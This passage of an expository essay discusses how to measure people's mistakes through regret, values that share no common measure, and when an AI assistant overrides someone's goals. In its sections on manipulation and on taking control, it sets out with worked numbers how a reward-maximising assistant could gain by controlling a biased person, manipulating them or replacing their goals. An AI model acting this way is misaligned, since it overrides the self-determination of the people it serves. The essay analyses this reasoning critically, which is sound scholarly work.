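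If a fully rational person must be able to rank every pair of options, perfected Joe would have to invent a ranking, arbitrarily if necessary. It would be odd to say that ordinary Joe had wanted the invented ranking all along, and nobody could find out what it would be.

Infante and colleagues also argue that the inner agent has no basis in psychology. The display affects how much Joe attends to taste and to health, which explains his choice of cake and his choice of fruit equally well. Calling one distribution of attention correct adds nothing to the explanation. Some economists identify the inner agent with the slow, reflective part of the mind rather than the fast, automatic part. Infante and colleagues reply that reflection evolved later and seems mainly to support the older processes, so we can't assume it could produce consistent preferences by itself.

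Another argument concerns methods that estimate a bias and then subtract it. In one proposal, a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once answered a survey about risky options. The doctor fits a model in which the patient distorts probabilities, then removes the distortion. The model might weight a 1% risk as if it were 5%, but someone who has just read that the risk is 1% does not believe it is 5%. The distortion helps predict the patient's choices, but it doesn't show that the patient reasoned wrongly. Infante and colleagues would accept the calculation as a way of tidying the data to fit a model, much as an economist might assign a single address to a job seeker with two homes.

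If they are right about Joe, his regret has no fixed baseline. Suppose cake is worth 6 to him when he stands in front of it and 4 when he looks at his waistline in the mirror, while fruit is always worth 5. Eating the cake then has a regret of 0 by the first valuation and 1 by the second, and no further fact determines which valuation is really his.

Hausman replied that we can sometimes identify the mistake without imagining an inner agent. If Joe cares about his health in general and deeply regrets his sugar binges, this is evidence that health matters more to him than sweets. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, answered that regret depends on the situation too. Joe regrets the cake when in front of the mirror, but if he had reached the cafeteria with too little money for cake, he would have regretted having to eat the fruit. We could ask him which situation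 brings out his true self, but his answer might also depend on where he was when we asked.

A defender of purification could instead define Joe's purified preferences as the consistent preferences closest to his actual ones, whether or not anything in his mind produces them. This removes the need for an inner agent. It may not give a unique answer, though, because Joe could become consistent by giving up cake or by giving up his intention to stay healthy. We could choose between these on the grounds that health usually makes people's lives go better, but that relies on a view about what is good for Joe.

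The argument against the inner agent is convincing for cases like Joe's, where the options are close and the reasons conflict, but it doesn't show that every choice is like this. We can allow for the dispute by calculating regret under each of a person's own valuations and reporting the range. Joe's regret for the cake runs from 0 to 1. Someone who overpays $100 a year for electricity probably has a regret of $100 under all of their valuations, so we can call it a mistake without deciding which valuation is the true one. Nina's regret runs from 0 to 6, and it is 0 if her choices in front of the shop show what she wants. Because the range includes 0, we still need a reason to disregard what she wants at the shop before we call her biased. Her intentions at home and her advance orders provide one, but someone who thinks her choices at the shop show what she wants could reject it.

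### Wants that do not fit on one scale

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question whether a reward function can represent what people want. They argue that people construct preferences from more basic values, such as health, beauty or honesty, and that some of these values have no common measure. Their example is a choice between a democratic country where one risks severe poverty and a country that offers material security but no political freedom. Someone may not prefer either country to the other, yet not consider them equally good.

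Regret becomes less precise in such cases, but some choices are still mistakes. Suppose we score each country from 0 to 10 for freedom and for security, and add a third country that is poor on both. The last three columns give the regret of moving to each country under different weights.

| Country | Freedom | Security | Only freedom counts | Equal weights | Only security counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
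| Free but poor | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Secure but unfree | 2 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 2 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 8 |

Moving to the third country has a regret of at least 4, whatever the weights are. For either of the other two, the regret can be anything from 0 to 8, and it has no single value if the person has no settled weights.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling decisions in three stages: people evaluate the options by each value separately, weigh the values against one another as far as they can, and then choose. An assistant could use these stages to decide how confidently to correct someone. If Joe thinks the cake contains no sugar, he has made a factual error in evaluating it. If he decides on fruit and absent-mindedly picks up the cake, he has failed to carry out his decision. If he gives more weight to pleasure at lunchtime than at home, he has changed how he weighs his values,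 and it is much less clear that anyone should correct him.

Preferences also change over time. Some changes come from learning, and an assistant can allow for these by aiming at what the person would want if they knew more. Others come from drift, from getting used to bad circumstances, or from a deliberate choice, such as taking up an art form in order to appreciate it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that in these cases the new preferences are no better informed than the old ones. An ex-smoker who no longer misses cigarettes and a prisoner who no longer misses going outside have both adapted to what is available, and both may have no regret under their present reward functions.

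### When does an assistant override someone's goals?

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that regret can help identify manipulation. An advertising system might pressure people into buying a product and then conclude from the sales that they like it. Drugs or brain surgery could change behaviour much more. Afterwards, one could say the victims are still perfectly rational but have new goals, or that their goals are the same but something else now controls their behaviour.

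Their Definition 11 adopts the second description. It starts with a planner-reward pair that fits a person's behaviour. An assistant's action *overrides* the reward function in that pair when it puts the person in a situation where their policy leads to high regret under that reward function. For example, a person with Nina's goals and no biases might normally walk to the café. An advertisement that truthfully announces a better lunch leaves her with no regret. One that manipulates her into eating a doughnut gives her a regret of 6, so it overrides her reward function.

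The definition has awkward results for people who already make mistakes. Nina has a regret of 6 before any assistant arrives. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that there is no natural zero, so an assistant that could make someone perfectly rational but doesn't also counts as overriding their goals. By this standard, a neighbour who could talk Nina out of her doughnuts but says nothing overrides her goals.

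We could instead compare her regret with what it would have been without the assistant. The neighbour would then not be to blame. But this comparison is hard to make when an assistant has been around for years, because nobody knows what habits Nina would have formed without it.

Neither version rules out an assistant that operates on Nina's brain so that she always walks past the shop. Her regret falls to 0, so the operation doesn't count as overriding her goals. Armstrong and Mindermann say their model does not yet capture mental integrity or self-determination, which are presumably the first things most people would mention in objecting to the operation.

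### What an assistant gains by taking control

An assistant that wants Nina to get as much reward as possible has a reason to take over, because she gets 3 if it leaves her alone and 9 if it controls what she does. The difference of 6 is her regret, so the more biased an assistant believes someone to be, the more it expects to gain by controlling them.

An assistant might replace even a perfectly rational person's goals. Suppose it can do so, and gives a 1% chance to the view that the person would then really want whatever they had come to pursue. It could make them devoted to something very easy, such as humming. Suppose a lifetime of humming would be worth 200 to them on that view but 8 by their original goals, and that leaving them alone would be worth 9. The assistant expects 0.01 × 200 + 0.99 × 8 = 9.92 from replacing their goals and 9 from leaving them alone. Armstrong and Mindermann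 compare this to Pascal's wager, in which a large enough reward outweighs a tiny probability. Limiting the size of rewards makes such cases rarer but does not rule them out.

*Should Robots Be Obedient?*, a 2017 paper by Milli and colleagues, argued that a robot that best serves people's preferences should not blindly obey someone irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann present their result as the darker side of that paper. They also cite it for the point that a robot with a wrong model of what someone wants can make disastrous decisions with high confidence, which makes disobedience risky too.

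An assistant has better options than obeying or taking over. Suppose it doesn't know whether it is helping Nina, who values a doughnut at 4, or the doughnut lover, who values one at 15. It could warn her that she will give in if she passes the shop. Nina would then know what Sofia knows and take the long street, while the doughnut lover would ignore the warning.

| What the assistant does | If a doughnut is worth 4 | If it is worth 15 | Average if both are equally likely |
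|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves her alone | 3 | 14 | 8.5 |
| Warns her | 8 | 14 | 11 |
| Takes her to the café | 9 | 9 | 9 |

If the assistant can only take control or leave her alone, it should take control when it is more than about 45% sure that she is biased. If it can also warn her, it needs to be more than 83% sure. If being marched past the shop bothers her by more than 1, a warning is better even if the assistant is certain she is biased. The case for control therefore depends on the size of her regret, what else the assistant can do, and how much she minds being controlled. An assistant that could alter her mind might also remove her objection to being controlled.

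These calculations treat freedom as one more item in the reward function. Hausman thinks the case for respecting people's decisions rests on more than their welfare. He accepts that researchers can sometimes identify mistakes and use purified preferences to measure how well off people are. But he and Brynn Welch object to policies that exploit people's psychological weaknesses for their own good, because these policies reduce people's control over their own choices in a way that rational persuasion does not. On this view, an assistant could know Nina's regret exactly and still be entitled only to talk to her.

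Sugden goes further and suggests thinking of public officials as the citizens' agents. Citizens may know that their choices depend on the situation and still want officials to respect those choices. An assistant that followed this view would let Nina have her doughnut. But the view does not settle what the assistant should do if she asks at breakfast to be kept away from doughnuts and then asks for one at the shop, because it cannot obey both instructions.

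Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that general-purpose assistants follow standards suited to their role and agreed on by the people affected, instead of aiming to satisfy a person's preferences. They still consider a reward function reasonable for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people are usually willing to trade one value against another. Different roles can call for different responses to the same expected regret. A dietitian Nina has hired to keep her off doughnuts may refuse to fetch her one, but a taxi driver should stop at the doughnut shop when she asks, even if the driver is equally sure she will regret it.

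Such standards would still contain normative assumptions, and people could agree on bad ones. But the standards could settle some questions before anyone is tempted by a doughnut, such as whether Nina can dismiss the dietitian immediately or has to wait until the next morning.
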